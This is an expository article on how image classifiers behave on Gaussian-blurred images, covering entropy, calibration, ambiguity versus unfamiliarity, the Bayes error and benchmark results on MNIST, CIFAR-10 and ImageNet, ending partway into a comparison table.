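# Testing image classifiers on blurred images: robustness, ambiguity and uncertainty

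## Background: blurred images and what a classifier should say about them

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes such as cat, dog or lorry. Researchers test classifiers on blurred images because real cameras produce them, through bad focus or movement, and because blur gradually removes information from a picture without changing its subject. The usual tool is Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted by a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation in pixels, written σ, sets the strength of the blur.

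When a photograph of a cat is blurred in steps, the animal is at first still plainly a cat. Some steps later, the ears and muzzle are soft enough that a viewer could defend either cat or dog, and by the end only a brownish smudge is left. An ordinary classifier returns an answer at every step. At the start, it should answer "cat" with near certainty. In the middle, it should give roughly even odds to cat and dog, and at the end it should spread the odds over everything the smudge could have been. A classifier that still answers "cat" with near certainty at the last step is overconfident, even though the photograph was of a cat.

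In *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) blurred a photograph of a golden retriever at σ = 0, 3, 6 and 9 (their images typically measure 224 × 224 pixels) and ran each version through VGG11, an older network trained on ordinary photographs. Taking the class with the highest probability gave a very specific answer every time, but the answer was wrong at σ = 6 and σ = 9. They also applied a second rule to the same probabilities. The classes form a tree in which golden retriever sits under hunting dog and hunting dog under carnivore, so one can add up the probabilities in each branch and take the most specific category whose total exceeds one half. At σ = 9 this rule gave "carnivore", which is vague but correct, because more than half of the probability was still on carnivores even though the most probable class was wrong. This is one picture, chosen to illustrate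 a method, but it is a good reason to look at all the probabilities and not only at the top answer.

### Scores, probabilities and entropy

The last layer of a classifying network produces one number per class, a score that can be positive or negative. A function named softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If all classes other than cat and dog have negligible probability, a cat score about 3.9 higher than the dog score gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and equal scores give 0.5 each. Unless the designers add a class for "cannot tell", the classifier can indicate doubt only by spreading probability across several classes.

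Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the standard measure of confidence, which is the probability of the top class. Confidence ignores how the other classes share the remainder. Predictive entropy takes that into account. It applies Shannon's formula, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give as

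H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. For (0.98, 0.02) the sum is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.644, or about 0.14 bits. For (0.5, 0.5) it is 1 bit. With ten classes, entropy reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits when every class has probability 0.1. Two outputs can have the same confidence but quite different entropy. An output with probability 0.5 on cat and 0.5 on dog has an entropy of 1 bit, while one with 0.5 on cat and the rest shared evenly among nine other classes has an entropy of about 2.6 bits.

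Whether to measure uncertainty by entropy or by one minus the confidence depends on what the output is for. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from a decision and a loss, and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action given one's beliefs. If the task is to state probabilities, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class, the expected loss is the entropy. If the task is to name one class, with a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the expected loss is one minus the confidence.

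### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Let x be the image exactly as shown, blur included, and y its class. The label distribution P(y | x) is the probability of each class given that image. Suppose we gathered every photograph in a large collection that would produce this same image after blurring. If 98 in 100 showed cats, the image would be nearly unambiguous. If half showed cats and half showed dogs, it would be ambiguous, and no classifier could be right about more than half of them. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on the images as given. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes ambiguous photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that usually has a thousand classes. In these photographs, several objects appear together or something hides the subject, and even an expert could not determine the class. Requiring a single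 answer for such images naturally raises the error rate.

The correct label distribution for a blurred image depends on how common each class is in the collection, as well as on the pixels. If nine in ten photographs are of cats, a classifier should give cat a probability of 0.9 when an image is too blurred to show any features, rather than treat all classes as equally likely. Some blurred images still contain useful information, because broad patches of colour remain after fine detail is lost. A blue image, for example, is presumably more likely to show a ship than a deer.

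A blurred image can be ambiguous even if the original photograph was definitely of a cat, because the classifier receives only the blurred pixels. How much those pixels leave open depends on what other information is available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when one feature is measured but can be separated when a second is added. Blurring does the reverse, removing features until classes that were separate overlap.

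A classifier can also fail on an unambiguous image. If it was trained only on undistorted images (a sharp-trained classifier), even a blur light enough to leave the cat obvious to any viewer produces an image unlike anything in the training set. This is unfamiliarity, the difference between a test image and the training images, and further training can reduce it. Mu and Gilmer (2019) isolate it fairly well in *MNIST-C*, a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits. Their simple network classified 99.22% of clean digits correctly, but only 93.67% of digits with motion blur, which smears the image along a line. After further training on motion-blurred digits, its accuracy on motion blur rose to 99.28%. Evidently the blurred digits had kept nearly all the information needed to read them, and the network had lacked only training on such images.

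Uncertainty caused by ambiguity is usually called aleatoric, and uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge is called epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Before a coin toss, we give heads and tails even odds, and no amount of study improves that prediction. Someone who speaks no Swahili might also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. Textbooks therefore often describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove.

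Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small example. A hidden bit is either 0 or 1. All training examples come from region A, where the labels are random and unrelated to the bit. In region B, every label equals the bit. A million examples from A leave the uncertainty about B at exactly one bit, and a single example from B removes it. Young distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. A classifier trained on sharp images and tested on blurred ones fits the second description only loosely, because sharp images of cats carry some information about blurred ones. Mu and Gilmer's results follow a similar pattern. Training their network on 30 other distortions, including Gaussian and defocus blur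 but not motion blur, raised accuracy on motion blur by only one percentage point, to 94.71%. Training on motion blur itself raised it by more than five.

Bickford Smith and colleagues complain that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several different quantities. "Aleatoric", for instance, can mean the randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the test labels, or whatever uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited data. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that in practice estimators meant for aleatoric uncertainty detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones do, and that epistemic estimators predict disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. It concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly. It is safer to use "ambiguity" and "unfamiliarity" as names for causes, which an experimenter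 can vary through the amount of blur and the choice of training images, than as names for numbers computed from a network.

A single set of class probabilities cannot show whether uncertainty comes from the image or from the network's lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is unknown. The probability of heads is one half in both cases, because averaging over the second coin's possible biases also gives one half. Similarly, an output of (0.5, 0.5) on a blurred photograph may mean that the pixels fit cats and dogs equally well, or that the network was never trained on similar images.

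### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A classifier that labels 100 blurred images with confidence 0.9 and gets 60 right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the day were often overconfident even on ordinary test images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reexamined the question with newer models. It found that even after each model's general tendency toward over- or underconfidence was corrected, calibration error rose for every model when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. Blurred images come from a different distribution for any classifier trained on sharp ones.

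Good calibration is not enough, however, because it is a property of groups of predictions. Suppose a test set holds 50 sharp photographs and 50 blurred beyond recognition, with half cats and half dogs in each group, and a classifier gives every answer with confidence 0.75. It gets all 50 sharp photographs right and, by luck, 25 of the blurred ones. Its accuracy is then 75%, so any calibration error computed over the whole set is zero, even though its confidence was too low on every sharp photograph and too high on every blurred one.

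Whether a classifier labels an image correctly is also a poor guide to how uncertain it should have been about that image. In the lecture slides *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Gala lists blur among the causes of insufficient information and states that uncertainty should be high on an ambiguous image even when the model's answer is correct.

### The label inherited from the sharp image

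Standard blur tests still score the answer against a single label. The best-known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 types of distortion, including several blurs, to the ImageNet validation photographs at five fixed severity levels. They define robustness as the probability that f(c(x)) = y, where x is the original, sharp image, y is its label, c(x) is the distorted image, and f(c(x)) is the class the classifier picks for it. They do not relabel the distorted images. They note that a corruption can be "benign or destructive" depending on its severity, and they count all five levels towards the score.

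This makes sense as long as people would still give the distorted image its old label. Mu and Gilmer state that condition explicitly for MNIST-C. They chose distortion strengths meant to preserve the content and checked the results by eye. For digits at a single moderate strength the assumption seems fair, and the recovery to 99% under motion blur supports it. It is much less safe for heavy blur on photographs from a thousand classes, many of them dog breeds. Enough blur must eventually reduce human accuracy to chance, as other kinds of damage do. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) describes a five-class task in which people stayed accurate until about half of the object was covered, then got rapidly worse, and fell to chance when the whole object was hidden.

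Past that point, scoring against the inherited label rewards the wrong behavior. If 100 smudges look identical, but 50 came from cats and 50 from dogs, a classifier that outputs 0.98 for cat on all of them and one that outputs 0.51 both score 50% accuracy. A third that declined to answer would score zero. On the smudges that came from cats, the first classifier gets full marks despite being nearly certain about images nobody can identify.

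Scores based on the predicted probabilities partly fix this problem. Under the logarithmic penalty, the 0.98 classifier loses 0.03 bits when it is right and 5.64 when it is wrong, an average of 2.84 bits, while even odds would lose 1 bit every time. Each inherited label is in effect one draw from the label distribution, so false certainty does increase the total penalty over many images. But one draw cannot show whether the confidence on a given image was justified, and the accuracy figure does not show whether 50% is a poor result or the best possible one. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) states that a single consensus label is the best estimate of the label distribution only if every other class has probability zero.

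Some researchers have treated blur as a source of ambiguity. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) applies blur and other distortions at severity levels 1, 3 and 5 to produce images on which classifiers disagree. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) assigned label distributions to blurred house numbers and small photographs, putting all the weight on the true class at zero blur and much of it on wrong classes at severe blur. The experimenters chose the rule that set these weights, so a classifier that matched them would have matched an assumption about how quickly blur makes a class unrecognizable. One can also measure how quickly this happens by asking people.

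## Applying Gaussian blur and working out what it removes

A Gaussian blur of width σ gives a neighbour x pixels across and y pixels down the weight

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

At σ = 1 pixel, a pixel's original value has a weight of about 16% in its new value. Each of the four nearest neighbours has a weight of about 10%, and a pixel three steps along the row has a weight of 0.2%. The weights sum to one, so a uniformly grey area doesn't change.

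The formula is the product of a horizontal bell curve and a vertical one, so software can blur along the rows first and then along the columns. For a kernel (the grid of weights) that extends N pixels in each direction, this takes 2(2N + 1) operations per pixel, compared with (2N + 1)² for a single two-dimensional pass, according to Lindeberg (2023) in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*. With N = 30, that is 122 operations instead of 3,721.

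### Why fine detail goes first

Any image is a sum of striped patterns with different spacings, directions and strengths, each of which rises and falls in brightness as a smooth wave. The frequency f of a pattern is its number of cycles per pixel, so stripes that repeat every four pixels have f = 0.25. Blurring averages a pattern with shifted copies of itself. Because the weights are symmetrical, shifts to the left and right balance, and the stripes keep their position and spacing. Only their contrast changes. The average of cos(2πfu) over all shifts u, weighted by the bell curve, is

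exp(−2π²σ²f²)

and the blur multiplies the contrast of the stripes by this factor. The table shows the contrast left at four spacings. Since σ and the spacing are both in pixels, it holds for images of any size.

| Stripes repeat every | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 98.8% | 95.2% | 82.1% |
| 20 pixels | 95.2% | 82.1% | 45.4% |
| 10 pixels | 82.1% | 45.4% | 4.3% |
| 4 pixels | 29.1% | 0.7% | under 0.0001% |

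Wide stripes remain visible because most of the pixels under the bell curve belong to the same light or dark band. When the stripes are narrow, the curve covers several bands, which average out to grey. Stripes lose half their contrast when their spacing is about 5.3σ, and much finer stripes disappear quickly because contrast falls exponentially with the square of the frequency. In a photograph of a dog, the whiskers and fur texture disappear long before the outline of the body as the blur increases.

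If someone blurs an image at σ₁ and then blurs the result at σ₂, the two factors multiply:

exp(−2π²σ₁²f²) · exp(−2π²σ₂²f²) = exp(−2π²(σ₁² + σ₂²)f²)

Two successive Gaussian blurs of widths σ₁ and σ₂ are equivalent to one blur of width √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Blurs of 3 and 4 pixels therefore combine into one of 5 pixels, not 7. Most photographs are already slightly soft, which adds to the blur applied in a test. If this softness is roughly Gaussian with a width of 1 pixel, the total blur width is 1.4 pixels in a test at σ = 1 and 4.1 pixels in a test at σ = 4.

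The σ = 5 version of an image can be made by blurring the σ = 3 version further, so heavier blur never restores anything that lighter blur removed. Lindeberg notes that a single row of an image never has more peaks and troughs after a wider blur than after a narrower one. Under some technical conditions, the Gaussian is the only kernel that simplifies an image in this way at every step. That makes it a good choice for a test in which the difficulty should rise steadily.

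### Blur width and image size

The severity of a Gaussian blur depends on σ relative to the size of the image. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, σ = 4 pixels is 1.8% of the width. On a 32-pixel copy of the same photograph, the size used in the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the equivalent blur is σ = 4 × 32/224, or about 0.57 pixels. Applying σ = 4 to the 32-pixel copy would be as severe as applying σ = 28 to the larger one. Benchmarks with fixed severity levels therefore need different values of σ for different image sizes.

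Even when expressed as a share of image width, σ is an imperfect guide to what a blur removes, because the subject may fill the frame or occupy only a corner of it. The same blur can leave a dog's ears distinct in a close-up and erase a dog at the far end of a field.

### Choices that change the result

The same σ removes different amounts of detail depending on whether the blur is applied before or after resizing. Shrinking a 500-pixel-wide photograph to a network's 224-pixel input size also shrinks any blur already applied, so σ = 4 pixels becomes about 1.8. Blurring after resizing keeps σ at 4. Enlarging a blurred picture enlarges the blur, so at the same σ, blurring after enlargement removes less detail than blurring before it. A 32-pixel picture enlarged to 224 pixels has no real detail finer than one cycle per 14 pixels, so blurring the enlarged picture at σ = 1 reduces the contrast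 of any original detail by at most about a tenth.

Plaud and colleagues, who made the blurred golden retriever images, blurred after resizing and kept their networks unchanged. Their images typically measured 224 × 224 pixels, and their kernel was 61 pixels wide, so it reached 30 pixels each way. At σ = 9, their strongest setting for the retriever, 30 pixels is more than three times σ, and the kernel cuts off less than 0.1% of the bell curve along each axis. Raising σ to 20 with the same kernel width would cut off about 13%. After the program rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, the image would look as if σ were about 15.

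Very light blurs are often weaker than requested, because most software samples the bell curve at whole pixels, and for small σ every sample except the central one is close to zero. Lindeberg finds that below a σ of about 0.75 the resulting kernel is substantially narrower than it should be. A nominal σ of 0.4, for instance, gives an actual σ of about 0.28. This hardly matters for large photographs, but light blurs on 32-pixel images fall in this range. An alternative set of weights, built from Bessel functions, has the requested width at every setting.

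Near the edge of an image, the blur kernel extends past the last pixel. Software may fill the area outside the image by repeating the edge pixels, mirroring the image or using black. Black filling darkens pixels at the edge by about half and pixels in the corners by about three quarters. At σ = 9 on a 224-pixel image, roughly 30% of pixels lie within 2σ of an edge. A network might then fail because its training images had no dark borders, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the failure to the missing detail.

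Rounding can completely remove detail that the blur has only weakened. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. For example, stripes that repeat every four pixels and vary by 50 levels above and below a mid-grey still vary by 14.6 levels after a blur with σ = 1, and rounding barely affects them. At σ = 2 they vary by only 0.36 levels, so every value rounds to the same grey and the file contains no stripes. The stripes remain if the program passes the unrounded decimals straight to the network. The appendix in which Plaud and colleagues describe their blur doesn't specify the border rule or the rounding, so anyone repeating the test exactly would need to check their published code.

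### Why blur cannot lower the Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, write the Bayes error, the lowest error rate open to any classifier, as

E[1 − maxₖ P(y = k | x)]

The lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is one minus the probability of each image's most likely class, averaged over all images. Blur cannot lower this rate, because anyone with the sharp images could blur them and run the best classifier for blurred images.

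Seeing the sharp image is usually an advantage, because blur can make different images look the same. Suppose two equally common sharp images become identical when blurred. One is a cat with probability 0.9 and the other is a cat with probability 0.2; otherwise, each is a dog. On the sharp images, the best guesses are wrong 10% and 20% of the time, or 15% on average. The merged image is a cat with probability 0.55, so the best guess is wrong 45% of the time. The average entropy of the label distributions also rises, from 0.60 to 0.99 bits. In general, the label distribution of a merged image is the average of the distributions for the sharp images behind it, and the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies.

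A single image can still become less ambiguous when blurred. Suppose a photograph equally likely to show a cat or a dog blurs into the same smudge as nine photographs that certainly show cats. The smudge has a 0.95 probability of showing a cat, so its entropy is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for the ambiguous photograph. But the entropy of each of the nine clear photographs rises from 0 to 0.29 bits, and the average over all ten rises from 0.10 to 0.29 bits.

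*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) proves for two classes that no degradation of a signal can lower the Bayes error. The error stays the same only if no degraded image can come both from a sharp image that favours one class and from a sharp image that favours the other. For example, a blur that makes images of cats indistinguishable only from other images of cats does not reduce the best achievable accuracy, however much detail it removes.

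Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022) give a simpler example of the same point in *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*. They generated two overlapping clouds of points whose centres lay one standard deviation apart, and all three types of classifier they tried reached the theoretical limit of about 69%. The best rule depends only on which side of the midline a point falls. Replacing each coordinate with its sign, one of the transformations they studied, therefore removes almost all information about a point's position without lowering the limit. The average label entropy does rise, because a point far from the midline now looks the same as one right next to it, and accuracy alone doesn't measure that loss of information.

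The argument also applies to software that sharpens images. Liu and colleagues conclude that if the type of degradation is known, restoring an image before classifying it cannot improve on the best classifier for degraded images. Restoration may still help a classifier trained on sharp images, because it makes the input more like the training images.

### Exact blur is reversible

The factor exp(−2π²σ²f²) becomes very small but never reaches zero. With perfect arithmetic, one could divide the contrast of every striped pattern by its factor and recover the sharp image, so two different photographs would never become identical and the Bayes error would not change. Gaussian blur on its own therefore makes nothing ambiguous. It shrinks the differences between images until something else can erase them, such as rounding, noise, a person's limited eyesight or a classifier's limited precision.

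Undoing the blur soon becomes hopeless in practice as σ increases. Restoring four-pixel stripes after a blur of σ = 2 requires multiplying their contrast by 139, which turns an error of one brightness level into an error of 139 levels. After σ = 4, the multiplier is about 370 million. This problem comes only from errors introduced after the blur. The blur weakens noise already in the photograph by the same factor as the stripes at that frequency, so restoring the contrast does not increase that noise relative to the stripes.

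The Bayes error for a blurred photograph therefore depends on more than σ. A network that receives unrounded decimals has more information about the original image than one that reads an 8-bit file, and possibly far more than a person looking at a screen.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier must distinguish two equally likely 32 × 32 pixel patterns that differ only in a faint stripe of 0.25 cycles per pixel. After the blur, a sensor adds random noise of the same strength to every pixel. The best method is to multiply the image by the stripe pattern, pixel by pixel, and sum the products. Over many noisy images, the sums for the two patterns form two bell curves of equal width. The separation d′ is the distance between the curves' centres divided by their shared standard deviation.

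The best dividing line lies halfway between the centres, so a mistake happens when noise shifts the total by more than d′/2 in the wrong direction. The highest possible accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For Metzner and colleagues' two clouds, d′ is 1 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, which matches their limit.

We assume d′ is 4 before any blur. Blurring weakens the stripe but not the noise, so d′ shrinks by the same factor as the contrast. For comparison, the last column shows the result for a broad stripe that repeats every 20 pixels and also starts at d′ = 4.

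| σ (32-pixel image) | d′, 4-pixel stripe | Best accuracy, 4-pixel stripe | Best accuracy, 20-pixel stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 1.16 | 72.0% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 50.6% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 50.0% | 81.8% |

By Zhang and Sun's formula, these accuracies are also the average confidence of an ideal classifier. If a real classifier's average confidence were still 97.7% on the fine stripe at σ = 2, it would be overconfident by at least 47 percentage points, and training it on blurred stripes could not raise its accuracy to 97.7%.

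The result depends heavily on the stripe's original strength. At a hundred times the contrast, d′ would start at 400, and the best accuracy at σ = 2 would still be 92.5%. At σ = 4 it would be 50%, as before. Photographs of cats and dogs differ in many patterns at once, with strengths that vary from one animal to the next, and nobody can write down the photographs' label distributions this way.

### Other kinds of blur

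Few cameras produce an exactly Gaussian blur. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light over a disc, which simple models treat as uniform. *Creating correct blur and its effect on accommodation* gives the closest Gaussian a σ of 0.55 times the disc's radius, though even this Gaussian removes more fine detail than the disc does. *Description and Evaluation of a Visual Acuity Assessment Paradigm* uses discs with radii of 12 and 37 pixels to imitate an eye that is 1 or 3 dioptres out of focus, looking from 2 metres at a picture 35 centimetres (1,080 pixels) high. If that picture were scaled to 224 pixels high, the matching Gaussians would have σ of about 1.4 and 4.2 pixels.

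Defocus can also reverse contrast. *Blur Unblurred* describes this effect in a pattern of stripes that gets finer while the defocus stays constant. The contrast falls to zero at one spacing, and then the stripes reappear with light and dark swapped. They vanish again at a still finer spacing and then return the right way round. Where the contrast is zero, the stripes are lost even without noise, yet some finer stripes remain visible. Gaussian blur cannot do this, because it multiplies every frequency by a positive factor that falls as the stripes get finer.

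Motion blur has a direction. *Efficient learning-based blur removal method based on sparse optimization for image restoration* models it as a kernel with weight 1/L along a line of length L and zero elsewhere. Stripes parallel to the movement keep full contrast, while narrow stripes across it fade. The direction of camera movement can therefore affect whether two classes become hard to tell apart.

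Downsampling reduces the number of pixels, which discards information, so it can't in general be reversed, even with perfect arithmetic. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, compared it with Gaussian blur in a face recognition task. They shrank test images to between 0.4 and 0.12 of their original width, roughly matching the resolution left by blurs of σ = 1 to 4 pixels, and placed each small image in the middle of a black frame. They tested one network trained only on sharp faces and another trained first on blurred faces and then on sharp ones. The network that started with blurred faces did better overall across the blurred test images, but the network trained only on sharp faces did better on the shrunken images at every size.

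## Measuring accuracy on blurred benchmark datasets

Researchers can calculate the best possible accuracy for stripes but not for blurred photographs, so they blur a standard test set and count a classifier's correct answers. If any classifier gets 90% of the blurred images right, the Bayes error for those images is at most about 10%. A low score is harder to interpret because another classifier might correctly classify the images that this one got wrong. Accuracy falls at very different rates on four common datasets, partly because the images differ in size and different details separate the classes.

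### MNIST

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. Digits differ in the layout of a few bright strokes on an empty background, such as whether a loop closes or where a line bends. These strokes extend across much of the frame, so a blur of about one pixel leaves most of the layout visible.

In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) trained a small convolutional network (a standard design that slides learned filters across the image) on sharp digits. They tested it on digits blurred at five widths, from σ = 0.4 to σ = 1 pixel. Accuracy was 97.42% on sharp digits and about 7 percentage points lower at σ = 1.

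Probably fewer digits became ambiguous than even this modest loss suggests. Mu and Gilmer tested a network trained on sharp digits on glass blur, which imitates frosted glass by shuffling nearby pixels. The network classified 94.01% of the blurred digits correctly, and 98.58% after further training on glass-blurred digits. Across all 15 distortions in their benchmark, most of the errors made by the network trained only on sharp digits were on digits that a person could easily read.

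A drop in accuracy is also a poor measure of how much information a distortion removes. Shifting a digit within the frame leaves its strokes just as sharp, but when Mu and Gilmer did this, the same network's accuracy fell to 56.33%, far below its score on any blur they tested. Training on shifted digits brought accuracy back to 99.07%.

### Fashion-MNIST

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, with ten types of clothing in place of the digits. Some pairs of classes, such as trousers and bags, differ in their whole outline. Others, such as shirts and coats, differ mainly in collars, buttons and other small features that disappear early as blur increases.

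In *Classification Under Ambiguity*, Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021) studied the effect of losing detail by reducing the resolution of every Fashion-MNIST image by the same factor, and repeated this for several factors. They had tried adding noise to MNIST, but its digits were so easy to recognise that they did not become ambiguous. Their classifier, an ensemble of networks whose predictions they combined, had an error rate of about 6% on the original Fashion-MNIST images.

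The ambiguity varied greatly between pairs of classes. At low resolution, ankle boots became hard to tell from sneakers, but T-shirts did not. Downsampling differs from Gaussian blur, but both remove fine detail throughout the image, so a single σ should also make some pairs much more ambiguous than others.

To measure the unevenness, Lorieul and colleagues let the classifier name several classes for each image and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among them. They compared two rules. Under top-K, the classifier names exactly K classes for every image. Under average-K, the number can vary from image to image as long as it averages K.

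Suppose half the images are unambiguous and each of the others fits three classes equally well. A classifier that always names two classes misses the true class on a third of the ambiguous images, so its overall error rate is 17%. A classifier that can vary the number names one class for each clear image and three for each ambiguous one, which still averages two, and it makes no errors. If instead every image fitted two classes equally well, both classifiers would give the same answers. The gap between their error rates therefore indicates how unevenly the ambiguity is spread across images.

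Lorieul and colleagues tested this on MNIST by replacing each label with a random draw from a small group of digits. When the groups were all the same size, varying the number of classes named per image hardly helped. When the sizes differed, naming exactly three classes for every image gave an error rate of around 10%, while naming three on average gave none. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap between the two methods widened as the resolution fell. These gaps depend on the networks' probabilities and may partly reflect errors in them, but the confusion between boots and sneakers supports the same conclusion.

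### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. At this size a cat's ear may be only a few pixels across, and people sometimes disagree about what even an unblurred image shows. Blurring obscures ears and muzzles more than colours and backgrounds, but several of the animals are similar in both colour and background.

Cavey and colleagues ran their blur test here too, with a larger network. Its accuracy fell from 86.92% on sharp images to 31% at σ = 1 pixel, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy dropped by about 56 percentage points, compared with 7 for MNIST at the same σ and nearly the same image size, probably because the network relied on texture and edges a few pixels wide, which a blur of σ = 1 greatly weakens.

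Cavey and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by training the network on images blurred at σ = 1, after which it scored above 80% at that blur width. The 31% figure therefore mainly reflects the network's lack of training on blurred images. The figure is also dated, and the network was modest even in 2020. They note that a better design had by then reached 96.11% on sharp CIFAR-10 images.

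*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, the 2026 benchmark built from images on which classifiers disagree, uses four classifiers on CIFAR-10. Two are convolutional networks and two are transformers, a newer design. One of the transformers is CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. On glass blur at severity level 3 of 5, the classifiers were wrong 64.6% of the time on average. All four designs date from 2022 or earlier, so this is not the best accuracy available in 2026, and one of the four could have done well despite the poor average.

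The errors in this benchmark were uneven across classes. As defocus, glass, motion or zoom blur got stronger, the share of images labelled "cat" often rose. Strong noise had a similar effect for "frog". The paper calls "cat" and "frog" attractor classes because images from many true classes get the same label.

Part of this shift could be legitimate, since a blurred dog may look as much like a cat as like a dog. One can check whether the classifier is at fault by averaging its probabilities over the whole test set. CIFAR-10's test set has equal numbers of each of its ten classes, and blurring doesn't change how many of the photographs are of cats, so correct label distributions would give "cat" an average probability of 10% at every σ. An average of 25% would mean that the classifier overestimates the probability of "cat" on average, however ambiguous the individual images are.

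How often a classifier predicts "cat" is less conclusive. If many blurred animals were each 30% likely to be a cat and slightly less likely to be a dog or a deer, even an ideal classifier would answer "cat" for all of them. All its errors on these images would be wrong "cat" predictions, even though its probabilities were correct.

An attractor class also distorts per-class accuracy. A classifier that predicts "cat" more often as σ increases may keep a high score on cat photographs while failing on everything else. Someone who tested it only on cat photographs might conclude that it was robust to blur.

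### ImageNet

ImageNet photographs vary in size but are much larger than the images in the other three datasets. Many of the thousand classes are easy to tell apart by shape, but more than a hundred are dog breeds, some of which differ mainly in coat or ears. Blur can therefore make a dog's breed uncertain even when the animal is still recognisable as a dog.

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) tested VGG-16, a leading network of the time, which had been trained only on sharp photographs. They resized each photograph so that its shorter side was 384 pixels, blurred it, rounded the result to 8-bit values, and resized it again before giving it to the network. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable, and which would be 0.5%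 for guessing.

| Shorter side given to the network | Sharp | σ = 4 (384-pixel image) | σ = 8 (384-pixel image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 76.07% | 56.34% | 30.15% |
| 256 pixels | 90.88% | 62.38% | 17.39% |
| 512 pixels | 90.76% | 19.76% | 3.41% |

At 256 pixels, the size that worked best overall, accuracy fell from 91% to 62% at σ = 4 and to 17% at σ = 8. The network was trained on sharp images and dates from the middle of the last decade, so these results do not show how current models perform.

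Each column of the table uses the same blurred photographs, so the differences within a column can't come from how much detail the blur removed. At σ = 8, the network's top-5 accuracy was 3% when the pictures were enlarged to 512 pixels and 30% when they were shrunk to 128. Shrinking a picture adds no information, so at least 30% was possible on these photographs, and the 3% result was mostly due to the network rather than to missing detail. Enlarging spreads each blurred edge over more pixels, which makes it less like the crisp edges in the training images. A blur of σ = 8 becomes equivalent to about σ = 10.7 at 512 pixels and about σ = 2.7 at 128.

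Vasiljevic and colleagues also simulated other causes of blur, again on 384-pixel images. When the network received the images at 256 pixels, defocus blur simulated with a disc of radius 8 pixels gave an accuracy of 60.97%. The Gaussian closest to that disc has a σ of about 4.4, so the result agrees well with the 62.38% at σ = 4. A straight horizontal smear 8 pixels long reduced accuracy only to 83.32%, and random camera shake, with paths drawn inside a 17-pixel square, reduced it to 69.02%.

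For the disc-shaped blur, they measured an average predictive entropy over the validation photographs of 1.18 on sharp images, 2.61 at a radius of 4 pixels and 3.80 at a radius of 8. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to probability spread evenly over about 3, 14 and 45 classes. The network became less certain as it became less accurate. In one of their examples, the true class dropped from first to sixth place at a radius of 8 pixels, but the network gave even its top class a low probability. They suggest that a vision system could ask for another photograph when its confidence is this low.

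The entropy was higher here mostly because the network had not been trained on blurred images, although higher entropy is the right response to an ambiguous image. After Vasiljevic and colleagues trained the same network further on a mix of sharp and blurred photographs, its average entropy at a blur radius of 8 pixels was only 1.66, and it was much more accurate. Evidently, far fewer classes were plausible for the blurred photographs than the sharp-trained network's probabilities implied.

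Expressing σ as a share of image size makes the results on the different datasets easier to compare.

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | σ | σ as share of size | Accuracy, sharp | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
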